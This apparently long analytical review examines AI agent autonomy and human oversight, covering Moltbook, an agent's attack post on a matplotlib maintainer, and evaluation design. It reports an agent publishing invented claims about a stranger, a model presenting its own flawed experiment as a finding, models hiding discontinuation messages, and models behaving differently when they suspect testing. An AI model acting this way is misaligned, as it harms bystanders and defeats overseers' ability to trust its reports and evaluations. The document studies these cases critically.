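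Companies' own data show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, the time horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google sees. These ratios are rough because the projections are not METR's own measurements. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

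The research institute Epoch AI tested six models on its own work and graded them by the standard it expects of its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met this standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about replacing a human reviewer with a model.

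When an agent scores 82%, a person may still have more than 18% of the work left to do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round with slightly older models in which Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing such a small token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Correcting that claim in the final report would take a minute, but someone would first have to realise that the experiment was faulty.

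Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). This figure describes how engineers worked and does not come from a trial, so it doesn't show how often people improved the code. In some cases the person may have supplied a goal that no model could have guessed, and in others they may have stepped in when the agent would have managed alone. To measure the improvement, Google would have to let agents finish a random sample of changes alone and compare the results with changes that involved a person.

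One Google project shows how much a person can add with a few decisions. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) left the model working unattended for 11 hours to speed up the codebase. Human reviewers then accepted two of its changes and rejected four. The accepted changes made one part of long sessions about 40% faster and cut the package's first import time by 21%.

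The post promotes Google's own model, so it probably describes a run that went well. Still, the job suited this way of working because the program already had nearly 17,000 automatic tests, nothing took effect until morning, and the reviewers had six changes to review instead of a night's worth of commands.

### Should full autonomy wait?

Zou and colleagues argue that it is too early to deploy fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings. Models make things up, they can misread vague instructions, and the law is unclear about who is responsible when they cause harm. Zou and colleagues prefer systems in which a person answers questions, corrects mistakes and takes control when the stakes are high. They would judge progress by how well agents work with people rather than by how independent the agents are.

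Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues had taken a firmer position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argued that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. On this view, better accuracy alone does not justify full autonomy, because nobody could stop the agent's remaining mistakes. The UK AISI incident supports this concern, since nobody was there to block Claude Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project.

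Zou and colleagues' argument about vague instructions is likely to outlast their others, because an agent cannot work out everything a person wants from a short request. The reliability argument depends on the task and is already weaker for software with good tests. The legal argument is weak because naming a supervisor makes it easier to decide whom to blame but doesn't improve the result. If an approval prompt hides the harmful part of an action, the supervisor takes the blame for something they couldn't see.

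Mitchell and Ghosh later argued that agents wear down the people who supervise them, which also complicates the case for keeping a person involved. This could be a reason not to build such agents, or a reason not to rely on supervisors.

### The cost of approving every step

People who oppose step-by-step approval can accept much of this. Their objection is that a person's attention is limited, and that constant approval spends it on the wrong things. Reviewing an action is worthwhile on average if

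p · d · L > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the reviewer stops it if it is, L is the loss it would cause, and c is the cost of the review.

If one action in 100 is harmful and the reviewer stops 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the reviewer has to answer about 735 prompts for each harmful action they stop. At 16 seconds each, the median for the shortest prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study, that takes more than three hours. That would be worthwhile to keep the choir's address book from a stranger, but not to prevent a typing error in a draft.

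Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research showing that people can take longer to check an AI's work than to do the task themselves. Zou and colleagues want people to stay involved, but they criticise existing evaluations for ignoring the time and effort this takes.

The evidence against requiring constant approval is strongest for work that is easy to test and undo, such as making a program faster on a separate copy. Automatic tests can catch many of the errors in such work, and a person can inspect the final changes. Limits on autonomy are most justified when an action affects outsiders or is hard to reverse, when the data are unfamiliar, or when only a person can judge whether the work is good. Epoch's research tasks fit this last condition because a model could complete every step and still miss the main finding.

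The right amount of human involvement can change from one stage of a job to the next. In a research project, a person may be most useful in choosing the question and deciding whether the answer is worth publishing. Zhu and colleagues recommend fixed code for the calculations in between, because they consider both human and model discretion a liability there.

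## Can an outsider tell whether the agent or its operator acted?

An outsider can often tell that software published a post, but usually can't tell whether a person told the software what to publish. The timing of posts helps much more with the first question than the second. Secure hardware can show that an operator had no way to log in to an agent's account, but the operator still chose the program that runs on that hardware. The best evidence is usually the agent's private log, which only the operator has.

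### A social network for agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents only. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that people install on their own computers. An OpenClaw agent has a personality file called SOUL.md, which both the owner and the agent can edit. After its owner connects it to Moltbook, the agent periodically reads the site and decides whether to post.

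Within days, agents appeared to have debated their own consciousness, written manifestos against humanity, invented a secret language and founded Crustafarianism, a religion about lobsters and moulting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Scott Alexander describes an agent that called a strike for 1 March and attracted two supporters. Another declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, far more than the site's active agents could have given it. Someone had also created a memecoin in its name.

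People could post on Moltbook too. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site's database was open to anyone on the internet. The database contained 1.5 million API keys, which work like passwords for programs, so a stranger could take over any agent's account. Fortune (2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz could also edit existing posts.

Closing that hole did not stop people from posting, because owners could still use their own agents' keys. Moltbook did test posting accounts. According to the instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent had five minutes to solve an arithmetic problem in garbled text, and ten failures led to suspension. But a person can solve the problem by hand or paste it into a chatbot. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, describes two spam campaigns that got past the test, with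 a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute.

Wiz traced the 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". However, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* that only 20,894 of about 1.6 million registered agents had posted by 2 February. The ratio therefore mostly reflects idle accounts and can't show how many posts came from people.

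### Automated, but for whom?

A person can influence a post without typing it, by telling the agent to write about a topic or by adding the topic as an interest in its SOUL.md. *When Agents Talk* calls this "delegated agency", because the agent carries out the person's instructions after they have left.

The agent eudaemon_0 shows how an automated account can still serve its owner. *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that it wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Some comments of more than 500 characters appeared within milliseconds of each other, so nobody was typing them one by one. Moltbook still suspended the account for a while because it failed the test for being an AI. But eudaemon_0 wrote mostly about trust between agents, and its regular job was building a security tool for its owner. Alexander noticed that the messaging app it recommended was its owner's product, and suspected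 an over-loyal AI, perhaps with some direct human control.

### Measuring the gaps between posts

The best-known attempt to separate people from agents on Moltbook uses OpenClaw's schedule. Moltbook's instructions tell agents to wait at least four hours between visits. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and that a person who prompts it will disturb the pattern. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts, s, by their mean, x̄:

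CoV = s / x̄

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so their coefficient is about 0.04. Gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 9, 0.5 and 14 hours have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of about 5.7, so their coefficient is about 1.2. Li treated a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting.

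In the paper's second version, which covers Moltbook's first two weeks, 15.3% of the accounts Li assessed leaned towards autonomy, 54.8% leaned towards human prompting, and 29.9% were unclear. Li could assess only accounts with at least five posts, which were 9,838 of 55,932. We don't know whether the other 82% were similar.

The result also depends heavily on which accounts the researchers include:

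| Analysis | Accounts | Share with a ratio above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Li, accounts with three or more posts | 7,807 | 36.8% |
| Li, accounts with five or more posts, over a longer period | 9,838 | 54.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, accounts matched to an owner | 10,659 | 20.1% |

This is partly because the ratio, as calculated above, cannot exceed √(n − 1) for an account with n gaps between posts. An account with three posts has two gaps, so it can't score above 1 however erratic its timing. The median agent in Luo and colleagues' sample had posted only twice, which leaves one gap and no variation to measure.

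### Irregular agents and regular people

An agent can also post irregularly with nobody prompting it, because it doesn't have to post on every visit. Suppose that it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time. In the long run, its ratio is

CoV = √(1 − p)

The agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. If it posts on half of them, it scores about 0.71, which counts as unclear. A change of schedule, or an owner who closes the laptop at night, could push the score above 1.

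A person can also produce regular posts by writing them in advance and having a script publish one every two hours. Li's regular accounts posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours, which is too often for an agent that visits every four hours and posts once per visit. Some of these accounts may have been agents that posted several times per visit or followed a faster schedule, but others may have been simple scripts. A script can just as easily post at random times. Timing can therefore suggest that a program published the posts, but it doesn't show who decided their content.

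Li also scored posts for other signs of human direction, such as advertising or a report that a task was complete. If timing and content both revealed human involvement, they should tend to pick out the same accounts. An earlier analysis found a weak link between the two, but in the larger sample the association was only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than chance would produce. Li suggests that timing and content capture different kinds of influence, which may be true, but the content scores still don't support the timing measure.

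### The shutdown

Li's main support for the timing measure comes from Moltbook's return after the security breach took it offline. Every agent then needed new login details. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under human direction returned first.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 36.9% figure matches the earlier sample, and the larger sample's figure is 54.8%. More importantly, every account needed its operator to reconnect it, so an early return shows that the operator was paying attention, but not that they were choosing the posts. Li contradicts this elsewhere, writing that scheduled agents needed no reconnection and resumed before human operators did.

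The shutdown could also have made regular agents look irregular. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for two days before the shutdown and two days after it, the single 68-hour gap would raise its ratio from 0 to about 1.9, and Li's method would class it as human-leaning. The only gaps that Li reports removing are those under one second. Most accounts that came straight back would have this long gap, while accounts that joined later would not, so the gap could explain much of the difference.

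### Who started the viral stories?

Li traced each of six viral themes to the first post that contained certain keywords. Three of the six accounts that posted first had irregular timing, one was unclear, and two had posted too little to classify. None was clearly autonomous, which Li takes as strong evidence that people staged the stories.

But so few accounts counted as autonomous that we would often expect this result by chance. If we picked four classifiable accounts at random, the probability that none would be autonomous-leaning is

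(1 − 0.153)⁴ ≈ 0.51

The keywords were also broad. "Existence" counted as a reference to consciousness, and "humans are" counted as hostility to humanity, so the first match may not have been the post that started the trend.

Li's other evidence is that the themes became rarer after the shutdown. Hostile posts about humanity fell from 0.43% of content to 0.06%, and Li treats a large fall as a sign that a theme depended on people. However, references to "my human" fell almost fourfold, more than references to consciousness or Crustafarianism, and Li attributes them to topic suggestions in Moltbook's own instructions rather than to people prompting their agents. A theme can also fade because agents find something else to copy.

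The absurdity of Crustafarianism doesn't show that a person wrote it either, although Li calls absurdity a hallmark of human writing. Two copies of Claude had already invented a stranger religion in the unsupervised conversations that led to Truth Terminal. Alexander reports that the founding agent's owner described the religion as "self organizing" and said it had appeared "while I slept". Li dates the first Crustafarian post to 20:40 UTC on 29 January, which was mid-afternoon in New York and before dawn in Shanghai. An outsider would need to know where the owner lives and what the agent's log contains to check the owner's claim.

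So Li's study shows that nobody has traced these stories to a clearly autonomous agent, but not that people were behind them.

Timing is better evidence when it links several accounts. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial sample, and they posted almost all of theirs on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would hardly match each other's timing this consistently, so one person or group probably controlled all four. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which suggests that a script selected the posts and a model wrote the comments.

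### What other studies could tell

Some researchers took Moltbook's description of itself at face value. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a society with no human users in the loop. According to *Agents in the Wild*, the agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion within days. Counting posts can show that these things appeared on the site, but not whether they arose spontaneously.

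Other researchers left the question open. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone cannot settle how much of the agents' behaviour came from human prompting. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) uses 61 days of data and still could not determine whether a given agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. This caution fits the evidence better, since an owner's prompt leaves no public record.

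Luo and colleagues looked for owners' influence in their agents' writing. Moltbook links each agent to its owner's account on X, so they compared 10,659 agents with their owners on 43 features, such as topics, mood and punctuation. On 37 of these, agents resembled their own owners more than chance would explain. The correlations were weak, with a median of about 0.07 and a maximum of 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match. But earlier research found that even one person's style on two platforms correlates at only about 0.10 to 0.15.

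If many owners had secretly written the posts themselves, that could explain the resemblance. To check this, Luo and colleagues removed likely human-run accounts in two ways. A test based on several features of timing flagged 8.8% of agents, and Li's ratio flagged 20.1%. Of the 37 significant correlations, 36 remained significant with the first method and 32 with the second.

They also point out that posts appeared at all hours, as they would if software were running continuously. This is weak evidence when thousands of accounts are counted together, because owners in different time zones would produce the same pattern.

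Agents without a public description still resembled their owners. Luo and colleagues suggest that these agents picked up their owners' habits from everyday conversations and files. This is plausible, but the owners could also have described those habits in the private SOUL.md, which outsiders can't see. In either case, an owner can influence what an agent posts without being present when it posts.

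### Locking the operator out

TEE_HEE, an agent on X, was an attempt to prove autonomy by technical means. Nous Research, which helped to build it, uses Truth Terminal as an example of the problem. Even if an operator faithfully passes on a model's words, followers have to take this on trust, because an operator who promises not to interfere still knows the account's password and could use it.

The builders therefore ran the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer chip. The computer's administrator can stop a program there but cannot read its secrets or change it. The handover worked as follows:

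1. The builders gave the program the login for an email account with no recovery options, and the program changed the password to one that only it knew.
2. It logged in to X and changed that password too, then switched the account to the new email address and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. It obtained an access token, which let it post through X's API.
4. The chip produced a signed certificate that contained the account's name and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the exact software that was running.

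Anyone can build the published code, calculate its hash and compare it with the hash from the chip. This is called remote attestation. If the hashes match and the chip is secure, the observer knows which program controlled the account. TEE_HEE also generated its cryptocurrency wallet's private key inside the chip.

The certificate is much stronger evidence than timing. Li's method would classify TEE_HEE as autonomous because it posted every 30 minutes, but it would also classify a person's script as autonomous if it posted on the same schedule. With the certificate, an observer can distinguish the two by reading the code to see whether it publishes prewritten text.

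However, the proof had gaps. The language model ran outside the protected hardware, so the builders had to trust OpenRouter, the service that passed requests to it, to return the model's real output. The published explanation still had "TODO" in place of some of the links an observer would need. The lock also lasted only seven days, after which the program revealed its login details to the administrator.

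Even a perfect certificate would leave the operator with much influence. The operator still chooses the model, writes the prompt and code, and decides how often the agent posts. The operator could also test 20 versions in private and launch only the most entertaining one, curating whole agents instead of single posts. If the agent reads replies, the operator can steer it by replying from another account, as any stranger can.

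Such a certificate shows only that nobody could post from the account by hand while the lock lasted, not that the agent was autonomous. An agent can act alone even if its owner cannot prove it, so Nous Research goes too far when it argues that an agent without a certificate is "just a sophisticated puppet".

### A hostile post about a programmer

Disputes over blame raise the same problem. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, in response to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The project required a person to be involved in new code, and he had prepared the task to help beginners learn. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

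In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh examined the agent's public record. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. It had researched and written its long posts faster than a person could. The posts contained invented facts and used straight apostrophes, whereas the operator's later statement used curly ones.

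This is strong evidence that a model wrote the post and published it with its own tools, but much weaker evidence that nobody told it to, because the operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any time during those 59 hours.

### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment. The Decoder reports that the operator denied having initiated the post or read it before publication. (The statement actually contains the words "I did tell it what to say", but the sentence around them makes sense only if a "not" is missing.)

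The operator said that the agent had often reported comments on its work, and that the operator had usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent had given the operator chances to step in, and the operator had told it to stop asking. When the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it only to act more professionally.

The operator also published the agent's instruction file, SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and one of its rules was not to be an "asshole". If the operator's account is true, ordinary boastful instructions were enough to lead the agent to attack someone.

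We don't know who wrote each of those instructions. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and defending free speech had appeared. The free-speech line misspells "amendment", which suggests that a person wrote it, but other lines read more like a model's writing.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He supports the last possibility by citing Li's study for an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. He misreads Li's figure of 54.8%, which is a share of the accounts that posted often enough to classify and amounts to less than 10% of all accounts.

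His odds are a personal judgement, but their order seems reasonable. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. But nobody can verify an anonymous statement, and the operator had good reason to play down any part in the attack.

When people admire an agent's independence, operators can also gain by exaggerating it. Alexander describes a Moltbook agent that promoted a product related to it, while the project's account on X claimed that the agent was doing so "autonomously". He thought that, at best, the project's own AI was advertising it. Claims of autonomy need evidence from someone other than the operator, because they can make an advertisement more interesting or an attack easier to forgive.

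The agent's own account is not much more reliable. In a later comment, MJ Rathbun wrote that its operator's guidance had come only after the incident, which supports the operator. But it also wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against relying on it.

### Does it matter who decided?

Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference to the people such posts harm whether the agent or its operator acted. If the operator ordered the attack, one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. If the agent decided by itself, careless operators could cause similar harm without meaning to. One of his readers objected that ignoring the difference lets people pass off deliberate attacks as accidents.

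Shambaugh is right about the harm, and the operator bears some responsibility whether or not they requested the attack. They gave the agent a blog, told it to respond without asking, and left it running for six days after the attack. But the reader is right that the operator's intent affects how much blame they deserve. It also affects what we learn about the model, which either failed to refuse a request to attack a stranger or, unprompted, treated a rejected piece of code as a reason to damage someone's reputation.

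GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, recorded what the agent did but not the messages it received. To learn more, an outsider would need the full session log and the edit history of SOUL.md. Shambaugh had asked for that history before the operator came forward, but the operator released only the text of the file.

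## How can a study separate the model's part from the person's?

A researcher who sets up an experiment can see the prompts and logs that outsiders usually can't. That still doesn't separate the model's part from the person's, because an agent's behaviour depends on several things at once. In shorthand,

B = f(M, C, S, O, E)

where B is the behaviour, M is the model, C is the character prompt and stored memory, S is the scaffold, O is the operator, and E is the environment, including the websites and strangers the agent deals with. Chance also plays a part.

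Suppose Robin, the choir's simulated volunteer, emails someone who left the choir years ago. The model may have been careless, but the mistake could also have come from an old note in Robin's memory, an address list that the scaffold cut short, a vague request from the secretary, or an outdated address book. To find the cause, researchers have to change one of these factors and keep the others the same.

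### What each arrangement holds fixed

In a fully autonomous run, the operator contributes only the prompt, the memory file and the permissions, all set before the run starts, so a researcher can copy them exactly and start again with another model. With a human in the loop, the operator also responds to what the model writes during the run. Another model would write different drafts, and the same operator would correct them differently, so the researcher can't change the model while keeping the operator's contribution the same.

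Real projects often mix several causes. Truth Terminal had one operator, who trained the model and chose its posts, so we can't tell how the bot would have developed under anyone else. The AI Village is better for comparing models, because all its agents have similar computers and usually the same goal. However, it runs only one copy of each model, with one memory, so a habit could come from the model or from its memory. The agents also share a chat, which makes each one part of the others' environment.

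### An operator who helps one model and hinders another

Suppose a study runs two models on the same tasks, with and without the same operator. These success rates are invented:

| | Without the operator | With the operator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Model B | 80% | 75% | −5 points |

The operator's effect is +20 points for model A and −5 for model B. The average is +7.5 if people use both models equally, but that figure describes neither model and changes with how often each is used. It rises to +17.5 if nine jobs in ten go to model A and falls to −2.5 if nine in ten go to model B.

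The operator can also hide a difference in the models' abilities. Model B leads by 30 points when the models work alone, but by only 5 when she is involved. Someone who tested them only with her help would think they were almost equally good.

Statisticians call this an interaction. Its size is the difference between the two effects:

(75 − 80) − (70 − 50) = −25 points

The operator could produce both results in the table while treating the models the same way, if she leaves about 78% of any model's right answers alone and corrects about 62% of its wrong ones. At those rates, she would raise the accuracy of any model that is right less than about 74% of the time and lower the accuracy of any better model. These two rates therefore describe her better than a single number would, though the prediction would fail if a better model's mistakes were harder to spot.

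Interactions take many runs to measure. With 100 runs in each of the four cells, the 25-point interaction would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The margin on model B's 5-point fall would be about 12, so the study couldn't show whether the operator had lowered model B's performance. It also couldn't show whether another operator would have the same effect.

### Crossing models, people and instructions

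A crossed design has every model work with every operator. A model then can't look better just because more skilful people chose it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used this design with models in both roles. Each of six models judged whether transcripts of real use, written by the same six models, came from a test. About 50 transcripts in each of the 36 writer-judge combinations made it possible to separate the writer's effect on the scores from the judge's. The writer accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, and models showed little bias towards their own family. The same design could pair six models with six human operators, although it would cost more to run.

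A study can also cross models with the instructions that operators write. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, gave 23 models chances to misbehave in 11 simulated workplaces, for example by hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. For each run, they set 12 factors at random and independently of each other, such as whether the prompt gave the model a goal or encouraged it to consult people. They then fitted the equation

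log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here p is the chance of misbehaviour, b is a starting level for each model and workplace, and each c is the effect of one factor F. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The equation uses odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four points. Using this scale can make some interactions disappear, but not the one in the invented example, because the operator makes one model misbehave less and the other misbehave more on any scale.

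Across nearly 629,000 runs, some of the largest effects came from instructions to pursue a goal, to act independently, or to avoid actions that people would disapprove of. An operator can therefore strongly influence a run that nobody watches. The study also found that the effect of a change could depend on the model. Adding irrelevant text to the workplace increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, and made almost no difference to Google's.

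Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the person's request the same for each pair of agents in *Computer Agent Arena*. A user wrote a task, two unnamed agents attempted it at the same time on identical cloud computers, and the user chose the better one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked above UI-TARS-1.5 in these votes but below it on three fixed benchmarks. Users supplied both the tasks and the standards for judging the agents, so either could explain the reversal.

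### Replaying a run with one change

A researcher can study one moment in a long run by saving the run just before it, changing one thing, and continuing from there many times. The replays of the UK AISI incident changed facts about the software maintainer in this way.

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, used the method to measure the effect of help. A small "student" model worked through a problem while a stronger "teacher" model read its reasoning a few words at a time. The teacher could interrupt once with a message, and the student then continued from that point. These interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%.

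In another version, the teacher first read the whole attempt and learned whether the answer was correct. Its interruptions then turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 1.2% of cases. A researcher who reads the finished run before choosing when to intervene has the same advantage, and will overestimate what a live supervisor could do.

A replay also needs a control that restarts from the same point with nothing changed. Random sampling alone would turn some of the model's wrong answers into right ones, and without the control, the study would attribute those corrections to the message.

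Some replays change the model instead. In OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, researchers take recent real conversations, remove the old model's last reply, and have a new model write a replacement. The person's words stay the same, but the person wrote them in response to the old model and can't react to the new reply. The old model's influence also remains in the earlier messages. When Li and colleagues replaced as many as nine messages at the end of each conversation, the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed.

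### Fresh copies, full logs and discarded outputs

Researchers can use fresh copies of a model to separate its habits from the effects of its memory. For example, they could start ten copies of the Village's Gemini 2.5 Pro with an empty memory file and ten with its old one. If only the copies with the old file blamed the software for missed clicks, the file was probably sustaining the habit. Researchers could also give the file to another model to see whether it picked up the habit. Short runs wouldn't show how such a memory develops over months, though.

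When a person is involved, the log should include every intervention, what the operator could see at the time, and what the agent was about to do. It should also include times when the operator looked and did nothing. Even a complete log can mislead, because people tend to step in when a run is going badly. Runs with interventions may fail more often than runs without them, even if every intervention helped. To correct for this, researchers could withhold help in a random half of the cases where the operator wanted to step in, provided a failure would do no harm.

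Operators should also publish the drafts they discarded, because selecting among many drafts can make a rare trait look typical. If the full archive is too large or too private to publish, the number of drafts and a random sample of the rejected ones would let readers estimate how common the trait was.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by how they select scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a team that writes a scenario in which a model faces discontinuation, then keeps changing it until the model misbehaves. The team removes the threat, sees less misbehaviour, and concludes that the model was protecting itself. But misbehaviour would probably have fallen after almost any change, because the team had kept the version that happened to produce it. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on random combinations of settings.

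### When a model suspects a test

A model may infer that it is being tested because no person appears in its input. If it then behaves differently, a comparison of supervised and unsupervised runs will mix the effect of that inference with the effect of supervision.

For example, suppose a model takes a harmful step in 10% of the runs that it treats as real and 2% of the runs that it treats as tests, whether or not anyone is watching. If it treats 60% of unsupervised runs and 20% of supervised runs as tests, it will take harmful steps in 5.2% of the unsupervised runs and 8.4% of the supervised ones. Supervision would appear to make the agent worse, although it had no direct effect. (These numbers are also invented.)

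Models can often tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found figures of up to 83% overall and 95% for agents' transcripts. These figures are best read as upper limits, because a model may not consider the question unless asked.

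Li and colleagues dropped one of Needham's questions because it assumed that real use always involves a person. Much real use doesn't, as when a company's software sends emails to a model for sorting. The absence of a person is therefore poor evidence that a model is being tested, but the model could still treat it as evidence.

In the most relevant measurement, Järviniemi and colleagues found that hinting to Claude 4.5 models that people would review their actions changed how often the models mentioned being in a test. The effect was about as large as that of a conflict between the model's goals and people's, which at most doubled the odds of such a mention. We still don't know how much a person's absence matters by itself, because a hint about later review differs from having a person in the conversation.

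Researchers can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the internal activity of six open models to distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign that it had recognised a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code differently in tests. When they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, a difference between test and non-test behaviour remained, at 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

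Models often behave better when they think they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. Telling the models that each prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then talked less about being tested and misbehaved more.

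The effect can also go the other way. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that some models complied more readily with harmful requests when there seemed to be no real consequences. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model will be a little less safe in use than in a test. They need to measure how much the model suspects it is being tested, both with and without a person involved, and try to make that suspicion equal. A believable task may help more than a detailed setting, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was.

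### When another model plays the user

Many studies of agents save time and money by having a second model play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time.

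People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o as a simulated user. People were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Simulated users also tended to give all the details at once and complain less, so the agent had less to work out. The people were playing customers from written instructions, so the study can't show how the agent would do with someone whose own money was at stake.

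The choice of simulated user matters too. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the user. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. On a smaller set of tasks with real users in the United States, it was 50.6% for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A single simulated user would hide this difference. (The two sets of tasks differ, so these results don't show how far simulation inflated the scores.)

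Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulations underestimate agents on the hardest tasks, because the agent succeeded on 30.8% of them with American participants and none with simulated users. Part of this gap probably comes from how they defined the hardest tasks, which were those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs. Some of those failures may have been bad luck.

Simulated users are still useful for quick comparisons that researchers can repeat exactly. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

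Automated checks of a simulated user are less reliable than that. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three earlier sets of checks each caught five or six of them. All three missed a simulated user that favoured one agent. Such a bias could create an interaction like the one in the invented example even if no real operator behaved that way. The paper's new checks caught all ten faults, but the same team designed both the faults and the new checks.

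Simulated supervisors also differ from human ones. In a study by Teo and colleagues, people teaching with brain teasers interrupted later and less often than models did, and were more likely to offer a hint than a full solution. A study that used models as supervisors could therefore exaggerate how early and how heavily people intervene.

### Field studies and controlled tests

Tekofsky calls the events of the AI Village "existence proofs" rather than controlled measurements. One case is enough to show that an agent can turn a charity's rejection into an endorsement, which few researchers would have thought to test for. Open-ended field studies can reveal such unexpected behaviour because they include months of old notes, strangers who don't reply, and other agents that repeat a mistake.

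But a single case doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs or what caused it. A field study is also weak evidence that an agent won't do something. Even if an agent never does it in 100 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, and the Village usually runs each goal only once. The closing of the Village's public chat can't show what people had contributed either, because too much else changed.

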